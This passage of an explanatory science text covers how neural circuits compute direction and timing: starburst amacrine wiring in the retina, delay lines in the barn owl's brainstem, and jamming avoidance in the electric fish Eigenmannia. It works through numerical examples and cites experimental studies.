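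Barlow and Levick then counted spikes, using two slits 0.28° apart that they could light separately or in sequence. The responses to each slit alone added up to 8.3 spikes on average. Lighting the slits in the null order produced only 1.6, so the first stimulus must have suppressed the response to the second. The preferred order produced 13.9. A veto alone would have left this total near 8.3, so the rabbit's retina must also boost its response to preferred motion. Barlow and Levick considered the boost less important. The null order gave fewer spikes than the sum at all four separations they tried, but the preferred order gave more only at the two smallest.

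They also guessed that horizontal cells produce the veto by inhibiting bipolar cells. Later work supported the veto but found that most of the inhibition comes from a type of amacrine cell instead.

### The starburst amacrine cell

The starburst amacrine cell gets its name from the thin dendrites that radiate from its cell body in all directions. It has no axon, and releases transmitter from swellings on the outer third of the same dendrites that receive its inputs. In 2002, calcium imaging showed that each dendrite responds more strongly to motion from the cell body towards its tip than to motion the other way. A left-pointing dendrite therefore responds best to leftward motion, and the cell as a whole has no single preferred direction.

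Starburst cells release GABA, which inhibits ganglion cells, and acetylcholine, which excites them. If a ganglion cell receives GABA only from left-pointing starburst dendrites, leftward motion inhibits it strongly and rightward motion inhibits it little, because those dendrites respond best to leftward motion. Bipolar cells excite the ganglion cell in both cases, so it fires mainly for rightward motion.

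*Two mechanisms for direction selectivity*, a modelling paper on the primate starburst cell, notes that removing starburst cells from mice and rabbits has the effect this account predicts: the animals lose their ganglion cells' direction selectivity, and also the optokinetic reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The evidence that starburst dendrites release GABA directionally was less direct, because researchers had measured the dendrites' voltage and calcium but not the GABA itself. In *iGABASnFR2 is an improved genetically encoded protein sensor of GABA*, Kolb, Hasseman and colleagues (2026) measured the GABA by making mouse starburst cells produce a protein that glows when it binds GABA. They found that the amount released depended on the direction a stimulus moved.

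### Recording first, then tracing the same cells

By 2010, recordings from pairs of cells had shown that a starburst cell inhibits a ganglion cell more strongly if it lies on the ganglion cell's null side, the side from which null-direction motion arrives. Nobody knew whether the starburst cells on that side made more synapses or stronger ones. It was also unclear whether the asymmetry depended on the position of the starburst cell or the direction of its dendrite. A wiring diagram could help, but a ganglion cell's shape does not reveal its preferred direction. Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011), in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, therefore recorded the cells' activity, then mapped the wiring of the same piece of tissue.

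They loaded the ganglion cell layer of a mouse retina with a calcium dye and imaged 634 cell bodies in a 300 × 300 µm area while bars moved in eight directions. Twenty-five were ON–OFF direction-selective ganglion cells, which respond to both brightening and darkening. Their preferred directions fell into four groups at right angles to one another, with four to eight cells in each.

The researchers then fixed and stained the tissue for serial block-face electron microscopy. In this method, a blade inside the microscope repeatedly shaves a thin layer off a block of tissue, and the microscope images each exposed surface. They cut 13,000 slices, each 23 nanometres thick, and used the pattern of blood vessels to find the recorded cells again.

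The researchers traced six of the 25 ganglion cells. Starburst cells make their output synapses where a swelling wraps around another cell's dendrite, so the researchers picked 24 contacts of this shape and followed the sending dendrites back to their cell bodies. All 24 cells were starburst cells. The traced ganglion and starburst cells came within 1.5 µm of each other at 9,260 places. At 831 of these, a swelling touched the ganglion cell, and the researchers counted these contacts as synapses. At another 2,650, a thin stretch of starburst dendrite touched the ganglion cell. The stain that made cells easy to trace did not show the inside of synapses, so the researchers checked their rule in a second, conventionally stained retina. All 43 swollen contacts they inspected there had the internal features of synapses, and the thin contacts had none.

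The synapses were unevenly distributed. The direction from a starburst cell body to its synapse differed from the ganglion cell's preferred direction by an average of 165° (standard deviation 52°), close to exactly opposite. Starburst cells within 45° of the null direction made 524 synapses, compared with 41 for those within 45° of the preferred direction.

Starburst cells off to one side of a ganglion cell made it possible to separate the effect of cell position from that of dendrite direction. Their connected dendrites pointed on average 24° closer to the null direction than the line between the two cell bodies did. The full set of contacts, including those without synapses, showed no such bias, so dendrites with other orientations were also within reach, but those pointing closer to the null direction formed more synapses. A starburst cell can therefore connect to a ganglion cell through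 one dendrite while another of its dendrites passes the same cell without forming a synapse. A diagram of only which cells connect to each other would not show this rule.

These results excluded several models. In one, starburst cells connect equally on all sides, and differences in synaptic strength alone produce the asymmetry. In another, starburst cells also excite the ganglion cell directionally, by releasing acetylcholine onto it during preferred motion. That would require synapses from dendrites pointing in the preferred direction, but there were very few. In a third, the positions of the cell bodies alone determine where synapses form.

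The map could not show whether null-side synapses are individually stronger as well as more numerous, or which transmitter a given synapse releases. Briggman and colleagues presumed the transmitter was GABA because of earlier paired recordings and because drugs that block GABA also block the ganglion cells' direction selectivity.

### How a starburst dendrite becomes selective

This explanation assumes that starburst dendrites are already direction-selective. In *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014) investigated how they become so, using the images that Briggman and colleagues had collected. They turned neuron tracing into an online game, EyeWire, in which volunteers coloured in cells slice by slice. Volunteers and laboratory staff together reconstructed 79 starburst cells and 195 bipolar cell axons from the OFF pathway.

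Two types of bipolar cell, BC2 and BC3a, made the most contact with the starburst dendrites. BC2 mostly touched them near the cell body and BC3a farther out. Earlier imaging had indicated that BC2 responds 50 to 100 milliseconds later than BC3a. Kim and colleagues proposed that this match between position and timing, which they called space-time wiring, makes the dendrite selective for outward motion.

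For example, suppose the near and far inputs are 100 µm apart, the near input's signal lags by 50 milliseconds, and an edge crosses the retina at 2 mm per second, taking 50 milliseconds to travel between the inputs. If the edge moves outward, it reaches the near input at time zero and the far input at 50 milliseconds. Because of the near input's lag, both signals arrive at 50 milliseconds and add up to a large voltage. If the edge moves inward, the far input's signal arrives at time zero. The edge reaches the near input at 50 milliseconds, and the lag delays that signal until 100 milliseconds. The signals then produce two separate small voltages, which a later threshold can block.

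More generally, with distance d, speed v and lag L, the signals arrive d/v − L apart for outward motion and d/v + L apart for inward motion. They coincide exactly only when motion is outward at a speed of d/L. At 0.2 mm per second, the gaps in this example would be 450 and 550 milliseconds, so brief signals would not overlap in either direction. The example's distance of 100 µm is also too long for the mouse's ON pathway, where bipolar cells contact only about the first 60 to 80 µm of a starburst dendrite. With inputs 50 µm apart, the best speed would be 1 mm per second.

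An older proposal was that the delay arises inside the dendrite, where signals from inputs near the cell body have farther to travel to the tip. Kim and colleagues argued that if this were the only delay, the voltage at the cell body should be larger for inward motion, but recordings show it is larger for outward motion. Their own model also includes something like a veto. BC3a responds more briefly than BC2, and its signal then dips below the resting level. During inward motion, this dip partly cancels the signal from BC2.

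Greene, Kim and Seung (2016), in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs*, found a similar arrangement in the ON pathway, with BC7 near the starburst cell body and two kinds of BC5 farther out. They had to infer from axon depth that BC7 probably gives the more sustained responses. Because the stain hid the synapses, both studies used the contact area between cells as a substitute.

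In *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2016) mapped a mouse retina in which synapses were visible and found a less tidy pattern. BC2's synapses overlapped with those of both BC1 and BC3a, which should weaken the proposed effect. BC7 connected near the cell body, but another group had found that its responses were brief, whereas the model requires sustained ones.

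Ding and colleagues pointed to a different mechanism, inhibition between starburst cells. In the mouse, neighbouring starburst cells inhibit one another on the inner third of their dendrites. In a simulation of one cell with six neighbours, outward motion excited the tip of the dendrite before the inhibition arrived, but during inward motion the inhibition arrived first. This is a veto like Barlow and Levick's, one stage earlier in the circuit. Blocking GABA receptors in mouse retinas made starburst dendrites less selective, especially at high contrast.

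Earlier work on rabbits had found this inhibition closer to the tips, and Ding and colleagues suggest that eye size explains the difference. One degree of the visual scene covers about 30 µm of a mouse's retina but 150 µm of a rabbit's, so an object moving at 10° per second crosses the mouse's retina at 0.3 mm per second and the rabbit's at 1.5 mm per second. The simulated cells became less selective below 0.5 mm per second when they had rabbit-like connections. With mouse-like connections, they remained selective down to 0.1 mm per second, as real mouse dendrites did when imaged. The two species therefore seem to have the same kind of synapse in different places to detect similar speeds in the outside world.

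Direction selectivity in the retina is degenerate, meaning that different mechanisms can produce it, and neither space-time wiring nor inhibition between starburst cells appears essential. Starburst dendrites stay selective when drugs block inhibition. Direction selectivity also survives when drugs block all bipolar input and researchers activate the starburst cells directly with light.

Direct measurements have since supported a weaker version of space-time wiring. Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity*, used a fluorescent sensor to measure the glutamate that bipolar cells release along ON starburst dendrites. The near inputs were more sustained than the far ones, as the proposal requires, but they did not start later, so the simple lag in the worked example is wrong for these cells.

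A difference in duration can still favour outward motion. During outward motion, the near input is still active when the far input gives its brief burst, whereas during inward motion the burst is mostly over before the near input begins. In a simulation based on these measurements, swapping the sustained and brief inputs reversed the preferred direction. But the arrangement helped mainly below 0.5 mm per second, while real starburst dendrites are selective up to about 2 mm per second.

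Srivastava and colleagues measured responses to stationary spots, which are a poor guide to how bipolar cells respond to moving objects. Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues therefore recorded glutamate release during motion, in both the ON and OFF pathways (*Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells*, 2023). When they put the recorded signals into a detailed simulation, the simulated dendrites became more selective for direction, but were still much less selective than real ones. Space-time wiring is probably one of several contributors to direction selectivity, along with inhibition between starburst cells and the electrical properties of the dendrites. How much each contributes at a given speed and contrast is still unsettled.

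### What the wiring settled and what needed recordings

The wiring diagram showed that much of the ganglion cell's asymmetry comes from its receiving more synapses from starburst dendrites that point in the null direction. The function of this pattern would have been unclear without recordings, which showed which directions the ganglion cells prefer, that starburst dendrites prefer outward motion, and that the relevant synapses are inhibitory.

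Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, made starburst dendrites respond equally to both directions by genetically removing a GABA receptor and activating the cells with light. The ganglion cells remained direction-selective. Hanson and colleagues attribute this to an effect of the wiring that the standard account leaves out. The timing of inhibition depends on direction because starburst cells' inhibitory and excitatory synapses onto a ganglion cell follow different patterns. Inhibition comes mostly from one side, so it arrives early when motion starts on that side and late when motion starts on the other. This is closer to Barlow and Levick's original scheme, in which inhibition had to come from the correct side but did not have to be directional itself.

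Huang, Taylor and Protti (2026), in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, separated the strength of inhibition from its timing. They used a dynamic clamp, a device that calculates the current a chosen set of synapses would produce and injects it into a living neuron. They tested 37 mouse ganglion cells, using patterns of excitation and inhibition based on recordings from rabbits. The full pattern for preferred motion produced about 16 spikes, and the pattern for null motion produced 0.1. Without the inhibition that motion normally evokes, the null response rose to 6.7 spikes and the preferred response hardly changed. When the researchers held the strength of both inputs constant and varied only when inhibition arrived, the cells were still selective, though less so.

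Making excitation equally strong in both directions also reduced selectivity, but researchers disagree about whether excitation differs between directions in a real mouse retina. None of the cells that Huang and colleagues could identify were ON–OFF direction-selective cells. Their experiment shows how a ganglion cell can combine such inputs, but not exactly which inputs the natural circuit provides.

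### Similarities and differences between fly and mammal

Kim and colleagues proposed that T4 and T5 in the fly correspond to the dendrites of ON and OFF starburst cells in the mammal. Many similarities support this. Both animals separate brightening from darkening before they compute direction, and both compute it on small dendrites by comparing inputs from neighbouring points. Those inputs differ in timing and mostly have no preferred direction of their own. Both animals have cells for four directions at right angles, and both combine a boost for preferred motion with a veto against null motion.

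The physical arrangements differ, however. Each T4 cell handles one direction, whereas different branches of a single starburst cell handle different directions. The fly needs a separate inhibitory neuron to reverse T4's signal, but starburst dendrites inhibit ganglion cells directly, so the reversal happens at that synapse. The boost in T4 comes from lifting inhibition just as excitation arrives, while space-time wiring relies on excitatory inputs that overlap in time.

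Very fine stripes produce reversed responses in some insects, but Barlow and Levick saw no sign of this in the rabbit. They did not take the difference as evidence that the rabbit uses a different algorithm, because the insects' error depends on the regular spacing of the facets in their eyes.

Mammals also have more than one circuit for detecting the direction of motion. Barlow and Levick suspected that a rarer type of direction-selective ganglion cell, which responds only to brightening, works differently from the ON–OFF type. *Spatiotemporally Asymmetric Excitation Supports Mammalian Retinal Motion Sensitivity* reports that bipolar cells with different timing connect to different parts of these rarer ganglion cells, ordered by timing along the axis of preferred motion. In a simulation, summing these excitatory inputs was enough to make the cell selective for direction and speed.

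## Delay lines and coincidence detection in the barn owl

The eye's optics cast different parts of a scene onto different photoreceptors, so an animal can tell where a light is almost directly from which photoreceptors respond. With other senses, it has to infer position, as Baden notes in *The vertebrate retina* (2024). The receptor cells of the inner ear are arranged by frequency, not direction, so an animal can locate a sound only by comparing what reaches its two ears.

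Barn owls locate sounds well enough to catch a mouse in complete darkness. One cue they use is the interaural time difference, the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so a path that is 6 cm longer takes about 175 microseconds (µs) longer, and the owl's head produces differences of up to roughly 200 µs. The full range of directions from far left to far right therefore spans about 400 µs, and two sounds 5° apart differ by only about 11 µs, which is far shorter than a spike. The cells that supply the delay in the fly's motion detector work over tens of milliseconds, so they would be too slow for this task.

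### Jeffress's three parts

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested how neurons might measure such small intervals. His proposal has three parts:

1. Graded delays: spikes from each ear travel along axons, and the farther along an axon a spike has to go, the later it arrives.
2. Coincidence detectors: each neuron in a row receives input from both ears and responds most when the two inputs arrive together.
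3. A map: neurons at different positions in the row receive different combinations of delays, so the position of the most active neuron stands for the time difference.

Suppose the row of detectors spans a strip of tissue 0.7 mm thick. Axons from the left ear enter at one face, axons from the right ear enter at the opposite face, and both conduct at 4 metres per second. Crossing the strip then takes 0.7 mm ÷ 4 m/s, or 175 µs. A neuron at the left ear's face gets the left signal at once and the right signal 175 µs later, so the two coincide only if the sound reached the right ear 175 µs before the left. A neuron in the middle gets both signals after 87.5 µs and prefers a sound from straight ahead. In general, for a strip of thickness L and conduction speed v, a neuron at distance x from the left ear's face prefers the right ear to lead by

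(L − 2x) / v

Moving 0.1 mm across the strip changes the preferred time difference by 50 µs, because one delay grows by 25 µs while the other shrinks by the same amount.

Jeffress's row uses the same delay-and-compare method as a half-detector in the fly, which has one delay and indicates a direction of motion. The row has many delays, so it can measure an interval.

### The circuit in the owl's brainstem

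The scheme needs spikes with very precise timing. Fibres in the auditory nerve provide this by phase locking: they tend to fire at a particular point in the sound wave's cycle, though they may skip many cycles. In most mammals phase locking fades out above a few kilohertz, but in the barn owl it persists to 8 or 9 kHz. The fibres pass this timing to a cluster of neurons on each side of the brainstem, the nucleus magnocellularis. Axons from both clusters run to the nucleus laminaris, where signals from the two ears first meet.

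Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described this meeting point in 1990, more than four decades after Jeffress's paper. They traced the magnocellular axons and found that those from the same side of the head enter the nucleus laminaris from above and those from the other side enter from below, so the two sets cross it in opposite directions, much like the axons in the worked example. They also recorded spikes from the axons inside the nucleus. The spikes arrived later the farther they had travelled from where the axon entered, and the total delay was close to the largest time difference between the ears that the owl's head can produce. Neurons in the nucleus laminaris responded to either ear alone, but they responded most strongly when the time difference between the ears offset the difference in internal delays.

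Each part of Jeffress's model has a physical counterpart, which satisfies the assignment test, and the measured delays are the right size. But the delays could also have come from the inner ear, where the wave set off by a sound reaches the receptors for high frequencies before those for low ones. If a detector received a slightly lower frequency from one ear than from the other, that mismatch would produce a delay even if the axons added none. José Luis Peña and colleagues tested this in the owl in 2001. They found that the two inputs to a neuron had closely matched frequencies and that the small remaining mismatches did not predict which time difference the neuron preferred, which is good evidence that the delays arise in the axons.

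### Resolving a tone's ambiguity

Phase locking leaves the direction of a tone ambiguous because every cycle is alike. A 5 kHz tone repeats every 200 µs. If the right ear leads by 50 µs, each peak at the right ear comes 50 µs before one peak at the left ear and 150 µs after the previous left-ear peak. The detector for a 50 µs right-ear lead therefore responds as strongly as the detector for a 150 µs left-ear lead, although the two represent directions on opposite sides of the head.

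Natural sounds such as a mouse's rustling contain many frequencies, and comparing matches across them resolves the ambiguity. At 4 kHz the period is 250 µs, so the false match moves to a left-ear lead of 200 µs. At 6 kHz the period is about 167 µs, and the false matches are a left-ear lead of 117 µs and a right-ear lead of 217 µs. Only the true value, 50 µs, appears at all three frequencies. The next value they share is 1,000 µs away, far outside the range of delays the owl's head can produce.

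Neurons in the owl's midbrain use this by pooling signals from detectors that prefer the same time difference at different frequencies. This account fits a 1999 report by Kourosh Saberi and colleagues that owls turned towards phantom sources when they heard a narrowband sound, and that widening the band removed the illusion.

### Combining time with loudness

The owl uses the time difference to find a sound's horizontal direction and the difference in loudness between its ears to find the sound's height. One ear opening sits higher than the other and they point in different directions, so one ear is more sensitive to sounds from above and the other to sounds from below. A separate pathway, which begins in a cluster of neurons called the nucleus angularis, carries information about loudness. The timing and loudness pathways converge in the midbrain on neurons that each respond only to sounds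 from one small region of space.

In 1984 Terry Takahashi, Andrew Moiseff and Konishi tested this division of labour by injecting a local anaesthetic into one cluster at a time. As the account predicts, numbing the nucleus magnocellularis changed the midbrain neurons' preference for a time difference but not their preference for a loudness difference, and numbing the nucleus angularis had the reverse effect.

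Peña and Konishi asked in 2001 how the midbrain neurons combine the two cues. A neuron that added them could respond to a sound at the wrong height if its time difference was a good enough match. A firing threshold could suppress these responses, so spike counts would not show whether the neuron adds. They therefore recorded the voltage inside the cells for many combinations of the two cues. Improving the loudness match should raise the voltage by the same number of millivolts at every time difference if the neuron adds, and by the same factor if it multiplies. Multiplication fitted much better. The recordings did not show how the membrane multiplies, which Groschner and colleagues later showed for the fly's T4 cell.

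### Small mammals seem to do it differently

Jeffress had human hearing in mind, and textbooks long presented his model as the mammalian mechanism too. In mammals, signals from the two ears first meet in the medial superior olive, whose neurons also act as coincidence detectors, as the model proposes. It is much more doubtful that mammals have the model's graded delays and map.

In 2001, David McAlpine and colleagues recorded from the midbrain of guinea pigs and found that the neurons' preferred time differences depended on frequency and clustered around an eighth of a cycle. Under Jeffress's scheme, they should be spread over the range that the animal encounters. For a neuron that responds best at 250 Hz, an eighth of a cycle is 500 µs, which is longer than any time difference a natural sound produces across a guinea pig's head.

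As a sound moves to the right, neurons on the left side of the brain respond more and those on the right respond less. Comparing the overall activity of the two sides therefore gives the sound's direction, regardless of where each neuron sits in a row.

In 2002, Antje Brand and colleagues blocked the inhibitory transmitter glycine in the medial superior olive of gerbils, and the neurons' preferred time differences moved towards zero. They proposed that precisely timed inhibition arrives just before the excitation from one ear and delays its peak. If so, the delay comes largely from a synapse, and the circuit doesn't need a set of axons of graded length. This explanation is still disputed. In 2015, Tom Franken and colleagues recorded from inside these neurons and concluded that the timing of inhibition does not set the preferred delay, and that the cell's own ion channels contribute to it,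 which also doesn't require axons of graded length.

### Why head size and frequency matter

Nicol Harper and McAlpine argued in 2004 that both arrangements are good solutions, but for different animals. They calculated which set of preferred delays would give the most precise information about direction for a given head size and sound frequency. The best set depends on how the range of natural time differences compares with one cycle of the sound.

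A simplified neuron shows the reason. Let its response be

½ × [1 + cos(2πf × (t − b))]

where f is the frequency, t is the time difference and b is the one the neuron prefers. Take a neuron that prefers zero, and move the sound so that t changes from 0 to 50 µs. At 5 kHz this is a quarter of a cycle, and the response falls from 100% of its maximum to 50%. At 500 Hz it is only a fortieth of a cycle, and the response falls to 99.4%, a change that would vanish in the noise. If the 500 Hz neuron instead prefers a delay of an eighth of a cycle, or 250 µs, the same movement raises its response from 85% to 90%. At low frequencies, then, a small-headed animal does better with neurons whose peaks lie to the side, so that natural sounds fall on the steep part of the curve. An owl listening at 5 kHz has about two full cycles within its natural range, and neurons with peaks spread across that range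 serve it well.

Head size may therefore shape these circuits, much as Ding and colleagues propose that eye size shapes starburst wiring in mice and rabbits.

Efficiency probably doesn't fully explain why the circuits of birds and mammals differ, though. Chickens have small heads and hear best at much lower frequencies than barn owls, yet Christine Köppl and Carr found a map of time differences in the chicken's nucleus laminaris too. Birds and mammals independently evolved ears suited to airborne sound, so the circuits may differ partly because they started from different places.

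### How far one species can stand in for another

The barn owl was well suited to testing Jeffress's idea because it is unusual. The physiologist August Krogh observed in 1929 that many problems can be studied most conveniently in some particular animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) contrasts such "Krogh organisms" with species that researchers develop to represent many others, and notes that Krogh organisms usually cannot support the same generalizations. Its example is the squid, whose giant axon made the membrane's currents much easier to measure. But the basic account of the nerve impulse turned out to apply very widely, so an unusual animal can reveal a common mechanism. Whether a finding applies to other animals depends on what they share with the one studied, and only work on those other animals can establish that.

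Using standard laboratory species does not solve the problem. In *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, Kaplan (2025) argues that neuroscientists mostly pick species for cost, convenience and convention, and rarely for how well they represent other species. He recommends paying more attention to comparative data and evolution.

Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, found that two sister species of deer mice respond differently to the same threat. When a dark disc of intermediate contrast expanded overhead like an attacking bird, 24 of 25 mice of a species from dense vegetation ran. Only 6 of 28 mice of a species from open fields did so, and most of the others froze. Early visual responses in the midbrain were similar, but the species differed in the dorsal periaqueductal grey, a region that helps start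 escapes in laboratory mice. Stimulating this region with light tended to make the first species speed up and the second slow down. Inhibiting it in the first species delayed escape until the timing matched that of the second. Someone who had studied only the first species could have confirmed their explanation by intervening on the circuit and still been wrong about the second.

Those mice at least behave differently, which suggests that their circuits might differ. There is no such clue in the sea slugs *Melibe* and *Dendronotus*, which both swim by bending left and right, with the same recognisable neurons generating the rhythm. In *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors*, Sakurai and Katz (2017) used the drug curare to block the synapses of one pair of these neurons. This lengthened the bursts of activity in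 *Melibe* but stopped them in *Dendronotus*. Replacing the blocked connections with artificial synapses, created with a dynamic clamp, restored the normal rhythm in both animals. Connecting the *Dendronotus* neurons in the *Melibe* pattern also restored bursting while the drug was still present, so the difference in wiring could account for the drug's different effects.

Species that share a cell type may not use it for the same function either. Baden reports that all vertebrates have signs of starburst amacrine cells, but nobody knows whether these cells always helped to detect motion or began to do so later.

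*Models and mechanisms* proposes "comparative process tracing" to justify extrapolation when an animal model and its target differ in ways that matter. Comparing owls with gerbils stage by stage is more useful than asking whether mammals have "the Jeffress model". Both animals have phase-locked input and coincidence detection, but they appear to differ in the source of the delay and in how the rest of the brain uses the result, so those are the stages to check in any other species, including humans.

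## Distributed comparison in the electric fish's jamming avoidance

The barn owl compares the timing of sounds at its two ears. Some electric fish make even finer comparisons between patches of skin all over the body, and use them to stop a neighbour from interfering with their electric sense.

*Eigenmannia*, a nocturnal South American knifefish, continuously produces a weak, nearly sinusoidal electric wave. Each fish has its own steady frequency, usually between about 250 and 600 cycles per second (Hz). Receptors in the skin sense the resulting electric field. A plant stem or another fish nearby distorts the field, which changes the strength and timing of the wave at the closest patch of skin. The fish can locate the object from these changes.

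A neighbour with a similar frequency disrupts the fish's electric sense. The two waves drift in and out of step, so the combined wave at the skin swells and fades a few times per second and masks the changes that objects cause. The fish respond by moving their frequencies apart, which biologists call the jamming avoidance response. A fish at 400 Hz lowers its frequency if the neighbour is at 404 Hz and raises it if the neighbour is at 396 Hz. The waves still interfere afterwards, but the combined wave swells and fades faster, and the fish's brain largely filters out fast fluctuations.

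### Why the direction is hard to find

To shift the right way, the fish has to know whether the neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own. The fish cannot tell from the rate at which the combined signal swells and fades, because a fish at 400 Hz gets four swells per second whether its neighbour is at 404 Hz or 396 Hz.

An internal copy of the fish's own rhythm would make the problem much easier. That rhythm comes from the pacemaker nucleus, a cluster of hindbrain neurons that fire in synchrony. Each volley triggers one cycle of the fish's wave. If other brain areas received the same signal, they could compare it with the neighbour's wave.

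Kawasaki (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Jamming Avoidance Response*, describes an experiment that ruled this out. Researchers silenced the electric organ with curare, but the pacemaker kept running, so they could still measure which way the fish shifted its rhythm. They then applied two artificial waves, one replacing the fish's own and one imitating a neighbour's.

Suppose the pacemaker runs at 400 Hz, the replacement wave is at 410 Hz and the imitation neighbour is at 406 Hz. If the fish compared the neighbour with its pacemaker, it should lower its frequency, because the neighbour is higher. If it compared the neighbour with the replacement wave, it should raise its frequency. The researchers found that only the difference between the two external waves mattered, so in this example the fish would raise its frequency. It must therefore work out which way to shift from the mixture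 of waves at its skin.

### Reading the sign from a mixture of two waves

Let the fish's own wave have frequency f and strength 1 at some patch of skin. Let the neighbour's wave have frequency f + Δ and a smaller strength, a. The mixture is still close to a sine wave at the fish's own frequency, but its amplitude and timing now vary slowly. If a is small,

amplitude ≈ 1 + a × cos(2πΔt)

time by which the wave is early ≈ a × sin(2πΔt) / (2πf)

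Changing the sign of Δ reverses the sine but not the cosine. The amplitude therefore varies in the same way whether the neighbour's frequency is higher or lower, while the timing shifts are reversed. A reversed sine wave looks the same as one that started half a cycle later, so the fish cannot determine the sign from the timing shifts alone and has to relate them to the amplitude.

With f = 400 Hz and a = 0.2, a 4 Hz difference produces a beat, or full cycle of swelling and fading, lasting 250 ms. The largest timing shift is 0.2 / (2π × 400) seconds, or about 80 µs.

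| Time in the beat | Amplitude | Timing with neighbour at 404 Hz | Timing with neighbour at 396 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1.2 | No shift | No shift |
| 62.5 ms | About 1, falling | 80 µs early | 80 µs late |
| 125 ms | 0.8 | No shift | No shift |
| 187.5 ms | About 1, rising | 80 µs late | 80 µs early |

A graph of these values, with amplitude on the vertical axis and lateness on the horizontal axis, traces a loop once per beat. The loop runs anticlockwise for a neighbour at 404 Hz and clockwise for one at 396 Hz, so the direction of rotation gives the sign of the frequency difference. When a wave comes early, falling amplitude means that the neighbour's frequency is higher, and rising amplitude means that it is lower.

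### Comparing patches of skin

To tell whether a wave is early, the fish has to compare its timing at one patch of skin with its timing at another, because the fish does not use its pacemaker as a reference. Kawasaki reports that the jamming avoidance response disappeared when experimenters removed the timing differences between areas of the body.

These differences normally exist because the two fields have different shapes. The fish's own current comes from inside its body and crosses the skin roughly at right angles everywhere. Receptors respond to current in that direction, so they all receive the fish's own wave about equally. The neighbour's current runs in more or less parallel lines, so it crosses some patches of skin at right angles and barely crosses others.

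Suppose the neighbour's wave has a strength of 0.2 at patch A and 0.05 at patch B. The timing then shifts by up to 80 µs at A and up to 20 µs at B, in the same direction. When A is 80 µs early and B is 20 µs early, A is 60 µs ahead of B, so comparing A with B gives the correct direction of rotation. But B seems 60 µs late compared with A, so the loop for B runs backwards and gives the wrong sign.

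The fish avoids this error by giving more weight to patches where the amplitude varies more. In the example, A contributes 0.2 × 60 = 12 in favour of the correct answer and B contributes 0.05 × 60 = 3 against it. For any two strengths a and b, the total is proportional to

a(a − b) + b(b − a) = (a − b)²

This total can never be negative, so it favours the correct answer whichever patch receives more of the neighbour's wave. It is zero only when both patches receive the same amount, and then there is no timing difference to use.

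A real fish combines evidence from many patches, and its brain need not perform this exact multiplication. Walter Heiligenberg, who led much of the research on *Eigenmannia*, called the arrangement a "neuronal democracy". *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology* calls it one of the first well-described examples of population coding, in which many neurons together carry information that no single neuron carries reliably.

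### From the skin to the pacemaker

Separate receptors encode amplitude and timing. P-type receptors fire intermittently, and more often when the wave is stronger. T-type receptors fire one spike in every cycle, as the wave's voltage crosses zero. Both types send their signals to the electrosensory lobe in the hindbrain, where each signal becomes less noisy.

Several T-type fibres from the same patch of skin converge on one spherical cell through electrical synapses. A spike out of step with the others cannot make the spherical cell fire on its own, so the cell fires more regularly than its inputs. P-type fibres excite one class of cells directly and inhibit another through intermediate neurons, so the first class responds to rises in amplitude and the second to falls, much like the ON and OFF pathways in the fly and the retina.

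The lobe contains three maps of the body surface that receive the same input from these receptors. In 1997, Walter Metzner and Jenifer Juranek inactivated individual maps to test whether knifefish use all three for the same tasks. The centromedial map was necessary and sufficient for jamming avoidance, and the lateral map for responses to communication signals.

Timing signals continue to one layer of the torus semicircularis, in the midbrain. There, small cells receive signals from one patch of skin directly and from another patch through giant cells, whose axons spread widely across the layer. A small cell's firing rate depends on the difference in timing between its two inputs. The layer therefore compares timing between patches of skin, roughly as the owl's nucleus laminaris compares timing between the ears. Catherine Carr, who later described the owl's delay lines with Konishi, worked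 out much of this circuit with her colleagues in 1986.

Adjacent layers carry amplitude signals, and the body maps in all the layers are aligned, so a short connection between layers can combine the amplitude and timing signals from one patch of the body. Some cells in the deeper layers are sign-selective, meaning they respond more either when the neighbouring fish's frequency is higher or when it is lower. In these cells, timing signals seem to gate amplitude signals. For example, a cell might fire when the amplitude rises only if the wave is also early. Researchers inferred this gating by varying amplitude and timing independently and recording the cells' responses. They did not trace the synapses responsible, so this step is less firmly tied to specific structures than the comparison of timing.

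Each sign-selective cell in the midbrain receives signals from a limited area of skin, and can reverse its preference if the neighbour's field changes orientation. The next stage, the nucleus electrosensorius, seems to pool signals from many such cells. Its neurons do not reverse their preferences, but some respond ambiguously. A neuron that prefers a neighbour whose frequency is 2 to 8 Hz higher than the fish's own may fire more for one that is 2 to 8 Hz lower than for one that is much higher.

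This nucleus has no obvious map of the body. Stimulating one part of it raises the pacemaker's frequency, and stimulating another part lowers it. Destroying either part on both sides of the brain removes only the corresponding shift, as the account predicts.

The ambiguity is resolved by the next stage, the prepacemaker nucleus, which connects directly to the pacemaker. Small neurons there fire more when the neighbour's frequency is lower than the fish's own and less when it is higher, and the orientation of the neighbour's field has little effect on many of them. Their extra firing speeds up the pacemaker. Metzner showed in 1993 that *Eigenmannia* slows its pacemaker by a separate route. Cells in the sublemniscal prepacemaker nucleus normally keep the frequency up, and inhibiting them lets it fall.

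Pooling also explains the fish's precision. Spike times in a T-type fibre have a standard deviation of about 30 µs, but the fish can respond to timing differences below 0.5 µs. If the errors are independent, averaging n spikes reduces the error by a factor of √n, so a sixty-fold improvement requires about 3,600 spikes. The fish can collect these from many receptors over many cycles. Recordings fit this explanation. The error falls by about a factor of three by the midbrain's timing layer, and some single neurons in the prepacemaker nucleus are nearly as sensitive as the whole fish. These neurons and the fish both become less sensitive when the neighbour's wave reaches only a small area of skin.

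### Behaviour as a guide to the circuit

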